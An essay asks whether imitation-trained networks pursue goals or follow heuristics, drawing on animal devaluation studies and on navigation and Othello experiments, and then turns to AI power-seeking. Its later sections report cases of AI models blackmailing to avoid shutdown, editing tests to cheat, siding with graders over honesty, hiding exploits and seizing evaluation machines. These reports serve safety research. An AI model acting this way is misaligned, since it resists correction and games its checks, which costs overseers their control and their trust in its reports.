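Psychologists use the second test, outcome devaluation, to find out whether an animal is acting to get a particular outcome or out of habit. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food for free. The researchers then gave one group of rats an aversion to the food they had worked for, and a control group an aversion to the free food. According to Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, the earned food was sucrose pellets, and the aversion came from lithium chloride injections, which made the rats ill.

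Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but no food came. In both experiments, the rats that had developed an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control group. A later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so the difference wasn't just an effect of having been ill.

Withholding the food was essential because, if pressing had still produced pellets, the rats could have learned to stop from the unpleasant result of each press. Without pellets, they had to combine two things they had learned separately: that pressing produces this food and that this food is now unpleasant.

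Bouton (2021) explains in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* that a rat is acting out of habit if it keeps pressing a lever at the same rate even though it would refuse the pellet. Habits often develop with practice. In a later experiment by Adams, devaluation reduced pressing in rats that had earned 100 rewards but not in rats that had earned 500.

Practice doesn't always produce a habit. In one of Bouton's experiments, rats could earn food only while a 30-second tone was playing, and about half of the tones brought no food. The rats still responded to devaluation after 66 sessions and more than 1,000 rewards. When every tone brought food, the rats did form a habit. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) also found that rats kept goal-directed control after long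 training if the reward depended on how many times they pressed the lever.

Passing the test doesn't require look-ahead. *Predictive representations* (2024) points out that the early experiments changed only how much the animal valued the outcome. An animal could pass by storing how often each outcome *o* follows each action *a*, written M(a, o), separately from how much it wants the outcome, R(o). The value of an action is then

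V(a) = Σ_o M(a, o) R(o).

Suppose pressing a lever brings a pellet 90% of the time and a pellet is worth 1, so pressing is worth 0.9. If pellets become worth 0, pressing does too, and the animal doesn't have to think through any later steps to work this out. But if the experimenter rewires the box so that pulling a chain brings the pellets, M, the animal's stored predictions of what each action leads to, is wrong until the animal relearns it. Devaluation therefore tests whether actions depend on the value of the outcome, while blocking a route tests whether the system can find another way to reach it.

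### What should an imitator of a rat predict?

Researchers could apply the test to an imitator by training a network on recordings of rats that press a lever for pellets and pull a chain for sugar water. They would then show it a rat falling ill after eating pellets. A network using a heuristic such as "this rat presses every few seconds" would still predict pressing, while one using a model of the goal would predict less pressing but just as much pulling.

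The correct prediction also depends on how much training the rat has had. If long practice has made pressing a habit, the rat will keep pressing, and a network that predicts a drop in pressing will be wrong even if it has a goal model. The best test would therefore include rats with different amounts of training and compare the network's prediction for each rat with what that rat did. A network that predicted a drop only for the rats that did press less would have learned when rats act to get the food.

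The network also needs to have learned that rats avoid food they ate just before falling ill. If no rat falls ill in the recordings, a wrong prediction may show only that the network hasn't learned this. Researchers could include recordings of rats that fell ill after eating other foods, and keep illness after eating the pellets for the test.

Rats can fail for a similar reason. Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain then pressing a lever, to get a sugar solution. After a single injection, the rats did less of the second action than a control group but just as much of the first. They did less of the first action only if they had tasted the solution again before the test. The researchers conclude that the first action depends on the value the rats have experienced, so the rats had to discover that they no longer liked the solution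 before that action would change. Without that tasting, the first action would have looked like a habit.

In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) propose a machine version of devaluation for agents that learn from rewards. An agent might keep working for a worthless outcome because it has only weakly learned which action earns which outcome, or because a cue triggers the action too strongly. To tell these apart, the researchers would train one copy of the agent briefly and another at length, then test what each has learned about the outcomes. They would also switch off the pathway from cue to action. If the agent then stops working for the worthless outcome, the habit was overriding what it had already learned. They expect behaviour alone to reveal little, because a network can solve such a simple task in many ways.

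The same steps would work for an imitator, and masking one of π0.5's two pathways was already an experiment of this kind. But when a cue influences an imitator too strongly, the network might be at fault, or it might have accurately copied the demonstrator's habit.

### Detours in Manhattan and Othello

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested how well networks navigate when forced off their usual route. They trained transformers on lists of turns through Manhattan, each beginning with the starting point and the destination. They generated three sets of routes from taxi records and a street map with 4,580 junctions: the shortest routes, routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths (to imitate traffic), and random walks.

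On new pairs of places, all three networks produced a legal route to the destination at least 96% of the time. The network trained on the shortest routes found the shortest one in 97% of cases. The researchers then replaced some of each network's turns with random legal ones, always leaving a way to the destination, and let the network continue from wherever it was. They did the same with moves in two Othello networks, one trained on championship games and the other on random play. These are the percentages of routes and games that remained valid:

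| Training data | No replacements | 1% replaced | 10% replaced | 50% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, shortest routes | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 |
| Manhattan, shortest routes with traffic | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 |
| Manhattan, random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 |
| Othello, championship games | 100 | 66 | 5 | 1 |
| Othello, random play | 100 | 99 | 97 | 99 |

The average training example for the shortest-route network has just under 40 turns. If each turn has a 1% chance of being replaced, about a third of routes that long would include at least one wrong turn. The share of valid routes fell by nearly that much, so a single wrong turn must usually have made the route invalid.

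The networks trained on purposeful behaviour did much worse than those trained on random behaviour. Someone taking the shortest route never makes a wrong turn, so the recordings contain no examples of recovering from one. The amount of data also differed, with 91 million random walks and only 2.9 million shortest routes. But the 31 million routes with traffic helped no more than the 2.9 million without it, so the variety of the routes probably matters more than their number. The Othello comparison is harder to interpret, because there are far fewer championship games than random ones.

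Even the random-walk network produced valid routes only 74% of the time when three-quarters of the turns were random. This fell to 51% when the researchers replaced each random turn with the legal turn to which the network assigned the lowest probability.

The detours mainly test whether the network has an accurate map. The destination was in the input throughout, so a network could have kept track of it and still got lost because its map was wrong. Vafa and colleagues checked the map by giving each network two routes to the same junction, with the same destination. The same turns should be possible after both. The shortest-route network passed this check for only 10% of the junctions and destinations tested, and the random-walk network for 50%. In Othello, where the check used two openings that led to the same board, the network trained on championship games scored 0% and the one trained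 on random play scored 98%.

A street map reconstructed from the random-walk network's routes had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. The network's occasional mistakes don't explain this, because a map reconstructed from real routes with mistakes added at the same rate was much more accurate.

A network can make legal moves almost all the time even if it has learned very little about the game. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which the players drop discs until all seven columns are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it uses no information about the board.

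### Using old knowledge for a new task

If a network has a general model of its subject, the model should also help it learn related tasks from a few examples. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests this idea with an "inductive bias probe". The probe gives the network a little further training on new tasks whose answers depend only on the true state of the world, such as the position on an Othello board, then checks how it generalises to new inputs. A network with a general model should treat two inputs alike if they lead to the same state, and usually treat them differently if they don't.

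In their main example, a transformer learned to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions were almost perfect. The researchers then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. It did badly, and when they searched for a formula that described its answers, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one sample, the formula made the force depend only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

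The comparison may be unfair to the transformer. A planet much lighter than its sun follows nearly the same path whatever its mass, so the recorded positions contain little information about that mass, which the comparison model was given directly. This difference could explain some of the transformer's poor force predictions. Even so, a network can predict orbits very well without using forces, as the astronomer Kepler did before Newton.

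The Othello results are more relevant to imitators. On new tasks, a transformer trained on Othello was no better than one without that training at treating two move sequences that led to the same board alike (0.70 versus 0.71 out of 1). The trained networks tended to group different boards that allowed the same legal moves. When a network was trained to reconstruct the board, its reconstruction often had some discs wrong but still allowed the right set of legal moves.

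This is compatible with the excellent results of the Othello network trained on random play, because that network only had to predict moves, and a representation can be reliable for the original task without being easy to use for others. A similar test for goals would take a network that predicts walkers' turns and train it on a few labelled examples to name the shop each walker wants. If the network already represents destinations, it should learn this quickly and also name the right shop for walkers on unfamiliar streets.

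### What would count as a goal model inside the network?

A goal model should be a single variable that the network uses in many situations, and changing it should redirect many actions in a coherent way. In symbols, if *z* is the suspected variable and z_B is its usual value when the demonstrator wants B, then

π_θ(a | s, z ← z_B) ≈ π(a | s, B)

should hold in many situations *s*. The left side is the network's prediction after researchers replace *z* with z_B, and the right side is what a demonstrator who wanted B would do.

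In the town with 100 junctions, researchers could edit the network's internal representation of a walker's destination, changing it from the church to the bakery. If the network uses a model of the goal, the predicted turn should change to the one that leads to the bakery at every junction where the routes to the two places differ, and stay the same elsewhere. If the network has a separate rule for each junction, changing one rule will affect only one turn.

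A stricter test would use newly closed streets or streets missing from the network's training data. The network might have one table of turns for the church and another for the bakery, with a variable that selects the table. Swapping that variable would redirect the walker at all 100 junctions, but the bakery table would still send him into a closed street. A full goal model would combine the new destination with the changed map.

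Researchers should decide in advance what the new action ought to be, because almost any change can look sensible afterwards. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) takes this precaution in a behavioural test. The researchers fix the expected action before the run and hide it from the agent, which chooses one of six actions, such as deferring or vetoing. The action should change in the expected direction when a decisive fact changes, and stay the same when an irrelevant cue changes.

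Reading a goal from a network's activity falls well short of this standard. In Vafa and colleagues' Manhattan networks, probes identified the current junction more than 90% of the time, even though the implied maps were incoherent. Vafa and colleagues also note that when probes can read many descriptions of the situation from the same activity, a probe can't show which one the network uses. Probing the step count in the corridor had the same problem.

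A failed swap isn't conclusive either, because the goal may be spread over several layers or stored in more than one place. Arghal and colleagues suggest this may be why their changes to a single layer had no effect. The cheese-seeking maze network comes closer to the standard, although editing its activity didn't redirect it in every maze.

### Results that can mislead

A network may fail a test because it lacks a skill, even if it tracks the goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this problem by estimating a model's abilities on simpler tasks, then comparing its behaviour with the best those abilities allow. With an imitator, researchers could give the network the demonstrator's goal directly. If it still predicts the wrong action, it probably lacks the skill to get from the goal to the action, and its failure on the original test shows little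 about whether it can infer a goal.

Persistence is also weak evidence of a goal. The same researchers had models build a 15-block tower and tested whether they would start again after it fell partway through. In a separate height-estimation task, they counted how many measurements a model took before it settled on an answer. They warn that language models can get stuck repeating the same output, so many measurements may reflect this repetition instead of deliberate effort.

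A single system can also use more than one mechanism. According to Bouton, forming a habit suppresses goal-directed control in rats without erasing it, and an unexpected reward or new surroundings can bring it back. A network may similarly follow the goal in some situations and a cue in others. If it passes 60% of the tests, it might have an unreliable goal model, or a reliable one that it uses only in certain kinds of situation. Researchers can tell these apart by repeating each test and checking whether the failures are spread across the tests or concentrated in particular situations, which the average pass rate doesn't show.

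The opposite mistake is to credit the network with a goal model when the test cases resemble its training data. This is especially likely with language models, because their training text describes many psychology experiments and the results. Schulz and Scheuber discuss a study in which GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it read about traumatic events and fell after it read relaxation exercises. They asked three models from other developers how a person would score, and all three predicted the direction and size of both changes. So GPT-4 may have given the answers that such texts make likely, without being in any state like anxiety.

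When a language model predicts that a character will stop working for a spoiled prize, it may be drawing on descriptions of outcome devaluation in the same way. Schulz and Scheuber recommend first asking other models to forecast the results, and treating only the results those models fail to predict as informative. They add that a correct forecast doesn't show that the tested system lacks the process, since a system that had it would give the same answers. They reviewed 43 studies, and none of those on text-trained models had ruled out this kind of imitation. Researchers can avoid much of the problem by training small networks from scratch, because they then know exactly which situations the data contain.

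### Can anyone refute "it's just heuristics"?

Any computation can be described as a list of rules. Even a program that searches a map for the shortest route consists of small rules such as "if this junction is nearer than the last one found, store it". If any rule counts as a heuristic, no experiment could show that a network isn't a bag of heuristics.

The post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* describes two noughts-and-crosses players that play exactly the same moves. One works out the best move by considering every possible continuation, while the other looks it up in a giant table. The post also quotes the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's criterion that a system is goal-directed if we can predict its behaviour in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve some goal. If the rules changed so that three in a row loses, the first player would adapt once it knew the new rules,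 while the table would be useless.

A commenter objected that a robot that solves mazes by always keeping its right hand on the wall seems somewhat goal-directed, although it has no model of the maze. By Shah's criterion, the robot is goal-directed only in some mazes. Its rule works where all the walls are connected, but if the exit is in the middle of the maze, surrounded by walls that don't touch the outer ones, the robot can circle forever. Assuming that the robot wants to reach the exit therefore predicts its behaviour well when the walls are connected and badly when the exit is cut off in this way, while the right-hand rule predicts it in both cases.

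Shah's criterion suggests a fair way to compare the two hypotheses. Researchers would write down a short description of each before the test and give each one the score

length of the description + Σ −log P(aᵢ | sᵢ),

where the sum covers only new situations and a lower score is better. If a description fails, its supporters can add a rule, but the rule makes the description longer.

Suppose researchers close fifty streets in the town, one at a time, and each time record the network's prediction at a junction where the usual turn is now impossible. Suppose also that the description with a goal and a map gives the network's actual choice a probability of 0.9 each time, and the list of old turns gives it 0.1. The penalties then total about 5 for the goal and map and 115 for the list. The list could include an exception for each closure, but specifying one of 100 junctions and one of four directions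 adds log 400, or about 6, to its length. Fifty exceptions would add about 300, which is more than the penalty they could remove. The list was also longer to begin with, so in this case the goal and map would describe the network better than a "bag of heuristics".

The comparison has to include the best short heuristics as well as long lists. The rule "take the open street that points most directly at the church tower" needs no exceptions for closed streets and might predict most of the detours. To distinguish this rule from route planning, researchers would need streets that point at the tower but are dead ends.

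Supporters of the goal hypothesis have to accept the same restriction, because otherwise they could explain any failure by saying that the network represents a more unusual goal, such as doing exactly what it did. Often the goal will predict behaviour in some kinds of new situation and rules will predict it in others, so the result will be a matter of degree. Shah writes in the comments that he sees goal-directedness as a continuous spectrum.

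### Is the goal only in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On their view, a measurement shows only how well a system fits the formal model researchers chose to describe it. Several descriptions may predict its behaviour equally well.

Part of their argument concerns tests of behaviour. Under one common definition, a mouse is directed towards cheese to the extent that "it is trying to get cheese" predicts its moves. If there is no cheese in the maze, every move is equally good, so random wandering fits the hypothesis perfectly. They think problems like this are easy to fix, and are more worried about how precisely to state the goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to stop it feeling hungry. With two mice in the maze, one may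 walk away from the cheese as a bluff, and modelling what each expects of the other quickly becomes too much to compute.

They also doubt that looking inside the system would settle the matter, since different systems can pursue the same goal in very different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. But two networks can do the same calculation with very different weights, so a shared goal is hard to detect from raw weights. The result is therefore weak evidence against the methods described here, which mostly study a network's activity in particular situations and then alter that activity.

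Another of their examples is a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow. It seems to be seeking cheese, but nothing inside it represents cheese as such. This makes its goal hard to identify by looking only inside the mouse. Researchers could resolve this with a faked cue, by putting a yellow block in one corner and white cheese in another and seeing which the mouse goes to.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) responds to this kind of scepticism by arguing that a measure of goal-directedness makes the interpretation explicit by specifying the candidate goals being compared. This concedes that the result depends on the candidates, but it also makes the claim testable. In Adams and Dickinson's experiment, for example, the control rats had also gone off a food, but only the rats that had gone off the food they earned pressed the lever less. They had therefore been pressing for that food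 in particular, not just for something to eat. A further experiment could separate narrower goals, such as pellets of a certain flavour.

Arghal and colleagues addressed a different objection, that behaviour alone can't distinguish a missing goal from a mistaken belief. They compared a model's moves with the map decoded from its activity, but this method depends on a probe to read the map.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that these measures may be useful in practice if researchers state their assumptions and use them in suitable settings, so their argument barely weakens the comparison between heuristics and goal models. An experiment can show that a network's predictions depend on where a walker is going rather than on how many steps he has taken, even if nobody knows exactly how to describe his goal.

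The list of candidates can still omit the mechanism the network uses. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a study of mice whose brain cells tracked how far they had got through a task, whatever the goal was. If a network worked this way, every attempt to find and swap a goal variable might fail, yet its behaviour would be far more organised than separate rules would produce. To detect this mechanism, researchers would have to change the network's record of its progress and check whether it skipped or repeated the corresponding steps.

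## What would the hypothesis change about the risk of power-seeking?

A well-known argument that advanced AI could be dangerous starts from how a system chooses what to do. Suppose it predicts what each available action would lead to and picks the one that best serves its goal:

a* = argmax_a Σ_o P(o | a) U(o).

P(o | a) is the probability that action *a* leads to outcome *o*, and U(o) is how good that outcome is for the goal. Suppose a delivery robot has a 90% chance of delivering its parcel if nobody interferes, and a 10% chance that somebody switches it off first. Its overall chance of success is 90% × 90% = 81%. If it can disable the switch, the small delay lowers its chance of delivering without interference to 89%, but its overall chance rises from 81% to 89%. It will therefore disable the switch, although nobody gave it the goal of staying on.

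This calculation doesn't depend on the parcel, so a robot with almost any other task would have the same reason. Money, computing power and influence also help with most goals. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, because very different goals give a system the same reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown.

The conclusion holds only if the robot, besides having a goal, knows about the switch, can disable it, and expects to get away with it. The goal also has to extend far enough into the future. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that someone who mainly wants to win a timed chess game shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to improve their play. Several theorems are meant to make the power-seeking argument precise, but Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the leading ones face five challenges.

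The shallow-heuristic hypothesis challenges the earlier premise that the system chooses actions by their consequences. If no demonstrator ever touched the switch, an imitator made of heuristics has no rule for disabling it and does not work out that disabling it would help. This reasoning applies only to systems whose behaviour comes from imitation. It does not apply to a network combined with a search program, as in the full version of Leela, because the search compares consequences.

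### Grace's case for optimism

Grace doubts that a useful system has to be the kind of agent the argument describes. Nothing physical can maximise a utility function, because the calculation is intractable, so Grace calls every real goal-directed system a pseudo-agent and places these systems on a rough spectrum. A thermostat is at one end, a system that also opens and closes the windows is further along, and a system that builds a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit is near the far end.

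Grace describes a large space between these of "weak pseudo-agents", which make some outcome much more likely without searching for new ways to bring it about. She imagines a machine built from a huge number of reflexes, such as "if body is in hallway, move North", that reliably tidies a house. Nothing inside it optimises for tidiness, so we shouldn't expect it to find strange ways to tidy a house or to succeed reliably in unfamiliar houses. An imitator made of heuristics would be similar, and in 2022 Grace guessed that machine learning was producing something more like this machine than like a utility maximiser.

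Some people expect such a system to turn into a maximiser anyway, because inconsistent preferences would leave it worse off, giving it a reason to correct them. Grace replies that the reflex machine has no reflexes that would lead it to change itself. Even a system that tried to correct its preferences might fail. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, and prefers oranges to pears but pears to apples. It notices a conflict about oranges and pears, and resolves it by lowering the value of oranges to match pears. It now prefers bananas to oranges, and its preferences are still circular.

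Grace also expects the market to favour weak pseudo-agents to some extent. If maximisers cause harmful side effects whenever their goals are slightly wrong, customers have a reason to buy less ambitious systems. Employers, similarly, often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. In one of Grace's scenarios, AI systems make strategic plans for Walmart and forecast its business, but they don't invent technology to manipulate everybody's brain, because that isn't part of the pattern of behaviour they were designed to follow.

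Results from navigation and robotics support part of this. A network trained on the shortest routes through Manhattan usually failed after one wrong turn, and robot arms reached for the soup's old position. An attempt to seize power would put a system in situations that hardly any demonstrator had faced, where a shallow imitator should do worst.

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argue that existing work already answers Grace's objections, or that stating the argument for risk slightly differently avoids them. Grace also says that present systems aren't the concern, so the optimistic case depends on whether future systems will still be weak pseudo-agents.

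### Copying people who seek power

People save money, cultivate allies, hide their mistakes and resist being fired. A network that imitates them can learn to do the same from surface patterns in text, using a rule such as "when someone threatens to replace you, mention what you know about them". It then makes a power-seeking move without calculating that the move would help it reach a goal.

Some language models behave badly when they face shutdown. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes tests in which a model working as an agent learned that it was about to be shut down and could use blackmail, espionage or data theft to prevent it. On average, Qwen3-32B misbehaved 54% of the time and Qwen2.5-32B 68%. Their written reasoning often appealed to self-preservation or urgency.

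The researchers then trained the models on documents that explained the values they were meant to have, followed by examples of the intended behaviour. The rates fell to 7% and 5%, even though the test situations were new. This counts against an explanation based on very narrow reflexes, which should have changed only in situations like the examples. But the researchers didn't trace where the original behaviour came from, so it's unclear whether the models copied it from people.

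An imitator with a goal model could be more dangerous than one with heuristics, even if it has no goal of its own. Suppose a company connects a language model to its email and bank account, and the model predicts what a ruthless executive would do next. An imitator with heuristics would repeat tricks that executives have used, whereas one with a goal model could work out a new trick for the situation, and the company's systems would carry it out. The danger would last only while the model was predicting that executive, and the same model could predict a scrupulous accountant just as well. Knowing whether an imitator uses a goal model or heuristics therefore doesn't establish whether it will seek power.

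Joe Carlsmith (2023) argues in *Scheming AIs* that "messy" goal-directedness may be enough for concern. Grace's spectrum lends this some support, since Grace puts people not very far along it but thinks they are already enough like utility maximisers to be alarming. In one Llama model, 28 neurons that each respond to a narrow pattern jointly add numbers, which shows on a small scale how messy parts can work together. If heuristics for making plans, noticing obstacles and trying again worked together in the same way, the system could pursue an outcome across many situations without any single variable that represents that outcome.

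### Imitation as a first stage

In April 2023, the programs AutoGPT and BabyAGI repeatedly prompted GPT-4 with a goal and a list of tasks in an attempt to turn it into an agent. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) recounts that the model usually wrote a sensible list but then lost track of it, or made an early mistake and became increasingly confused. We would expect roughly this behaviour from an imitator that has drifted outside its training distribution.

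Agents became much more reliable after developers put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, quotes an executive at Scale AI, which supplies training data to several large developers. The executive said that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning by February 2026, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, expects robots to be trained the same way, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning in simulation.

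Reinforcement learning changes what training asks for. Instead of matching a demonstrator's actions, the network tries to complete a task, and training raises its expected reward,

J(θ) = E[R(τ)],

where τ is one whole attempt by the network and R(τ) is its score. An action can now become more common even if no demonstrator ever took it, provided that it leads to a higher score. The network also practises from situations that its own mistakes create, so it can learn to recover from them. Both of these weaken the reasons for expecting a shallow imitator to be harmless.

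Training with rewards doesn't guarantee that a network will develop a goal. The cheese-seeking maze network learned from rewards and still picked up a habit of heading for the top right corner. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes a view on which reward builds a combination of context-dependent patterns into a network without becoming its aim. Others expect systems that want reward, or that end up with almost arbitrary long-term goals. Redwood argues that all of these are possible because each would produce behaviour that training reinforces.

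### Does later training teach a model to please its grader?

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested one of these possibilities in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader (the automated process that scores its work) rewards. A model whose goal is to satisfy its grader behaves like one whose goal is to do what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend, so the researchers made the two conflict.

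They trained two copies of a model on invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers code with single quotation marks and users prefer double ones. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. Neither style affects how the code runs, and the documents never show a model choosing between them. If R₁ and R₂ are the rates at which the two copies use single quotation marks, the score is

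log(R₁/(1 − R₁)) − log(R₂/(1 − R₂)).

For example, rates of 80% and 30% would give a score of about 2.2. A positive score means the model sides with the grader.

The preferences had to conflict because, in early experiments that described only one party's preference, models often assumed that the others shared it. Højmark and colleagues also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a model might recognise the test and give the answer it thought the researchers wanted.

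They applied the method to four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, using versions without safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. The shift towards the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

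A further test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then complete a task that it couldn't finish without breaking the promise. These are the percentages of attempts in which it broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40 | 24 |
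| Late in the run | 87 | 9 |

The late version broke promises at a rate close to this 87% before it read any of the documents, so the documents didn't cause the behaviour. The belief that honesty would be rewarded mostly stopped it. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

Changing one belief changed what the model did in many tasks, which is a behavioural analogue of swapping a goal variable. Another result suggests that the tendency can be broader than a collection of tricks. Redwood Research had trained a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks in which it learned to cheat by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues never mentioned that trick in their documents, yet the cheating model shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. In a second model, Kimi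 K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

A model that followed the rule "do whatever the grader is said to like" would also pass these tests. The rule uses a representation of what is rewarded but doesn't require the model to look for new ways to get rewarded. Some models do look for new ways. For example, Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation in which GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests.

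The evidence of an increase comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short programming problems. Training on the documents may have changed the models in other ways too. The researchers also had to refine their recipe extensively before it worked reliably, so a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret. And the method can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal.

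### Why varied training could favour a general strategy

A trait can spread during reinforcement learning even if the reward never mentions it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average level in one round is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄,

where *z* is the level of the trait in an attempt, *w* is how strongly selection favours that attempt, and w̄ is the average of *w*. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 20% of its attempts. Those attempts succeed 60% of the time and the rest 50%, and each kind becomes more common in proportion to its success. The covariance is 0.016 and the average success rate is 0.52, so the share rises by about 3 points, to 23%. If the advantage stays the same, it passes 90% after twenty rounds.

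In a toy version of this experiment, a trait that was correlated with good actions became more common even though the reward didn't depend on it, and a negatively correlated trait became rarer. A trait that none of the available actions displayed couldn't change. Imitation therefore matters even for a system later trained with reinforcement learning, because it supplies the behaviours that reinforcement learning selects from. A habit of bluffing or grabbing extra permissions, copied from people, could become more common if it tended to accompany success.

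*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Van der Weij and colleagues checked it on several reinforcement learning set-ups and models. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

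To see why, suppose training lasts 100 rounds. A local trick works in only one environment, and each round there multiplies its odds by 1.2. A general strategy, thinking about the grader, works in every environment, but each round multiplies its odds by only 1.1. If all the rounds take place in one environment, the trick's odds grow about 80 million times and the general strategy's 14,000 times. If the rounds are split evenly among twenty environments, each trick gets five rounds and its odds grow 2.5 times, while the general strategy's odds still grow 14,000 times. A forum post, *Physics of RL*, reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model in which even a strategy that is very rare at first can dominate if training is diverse enough.

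Varied training also taught robots to follow a moved target instead of returning to the target's old position. More variety can thus remove shallow shortcuts and, by the same pressure, strengthen a general strategy that nobody wanted. The o3 experiment can't confirm this prediction, because it compared stages of one run rather than runs with more and less variety. The framework also describes only the direction of the pressure, which can't make a strategy common unless the strategy appears in some attempts and keeps its advantage.

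A strategy that spreads widely can also be a good one. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning aimed at beneficial traits also improved behaviour outside the areas used for training, and that the improvement persisted under adversarial pressure.

### Erratic failures and persistent ones

If heuristics control a system, its harmful behaviour should depend on details that have little to do with what the behaviour would achieve. For example, it might threaten an engineer when the scenario reads like a thriller but accept shutdown when a maintenance notice presents the same facts. If a goal controls the system, its behaviour should depend much less on the wording than on whether shutdown would prevent it from achieving the goal. If one way of avoiding shutdown is blocked, it should also look for another.

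Persistence matters because taking power requires many steps. If a plan has ten steps and each works 90% of the time, a system that stops after any failure completes the plan 35% of the time. A system that detects each failure and gets a second, independent try completes it 90% of the time. A heuristic system can still do serious damage in one step, such as deleting a database. With thousands of copies running, even rare harmful actions will happen often. But these actions shouldn't build on one another, except where the training data contain a routine for the whole sequence.

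Models trained on tasks they could cheat at show an intermediate pattern. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments it could find. The model learned to cheat resourcefully on graded tasks. It behaved no worse than the ordinary model on requests unrelated to hacking or grading, such as requests for help with a terrorist plot, unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible. Its misbehaviour was tied to a context, as the heuristic hypothesis predicts, but was general and inventive within that context. In earlier experiments by Owain Evans and others, misbehaviour was less contained, and models trained to write insecure code gave violent and dangerous advice on unrelated subjects.

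Seeking reward is also a narrower aim than those usually assumed in the power-seeking argument. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* points out that a reward-seeker cares only about the reward for its current actions, so copies of it generally have no common goal to conspire over. According to the post, such systems are easier to defend against than schemers, which behave well to gain power later, but even reward-seekers would probably pose an enormous risk if they became vastly more capable than people.

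In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and eventually took over the computers that ran their evaluation. According to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, which summarises lectures by the AI safety researcher Christiano (2026), the agents acted almost as they would have in an attempted takeover, but they didn't treat humans as obstacles or aim to take over completely. Their behaviour was far more coherent than that of a robot closing its gripper on air, so the fragility of systems trained only to imitate is poor evidence about agents like these.

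The two kinds of failure also need different responses. If a system relies on heuristics, wider testing should reveal more of its failures, but correcting one may not correct the others. For example, π0.5 learned to follow a new destination but still picked up the wrong object. A system that pursues its grader's approval may pass every test because it can tell what the test rewards. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against its bad behaviour could change only its beliefs about what graders want, so it might still behave differently when it thinks nobody is grading.
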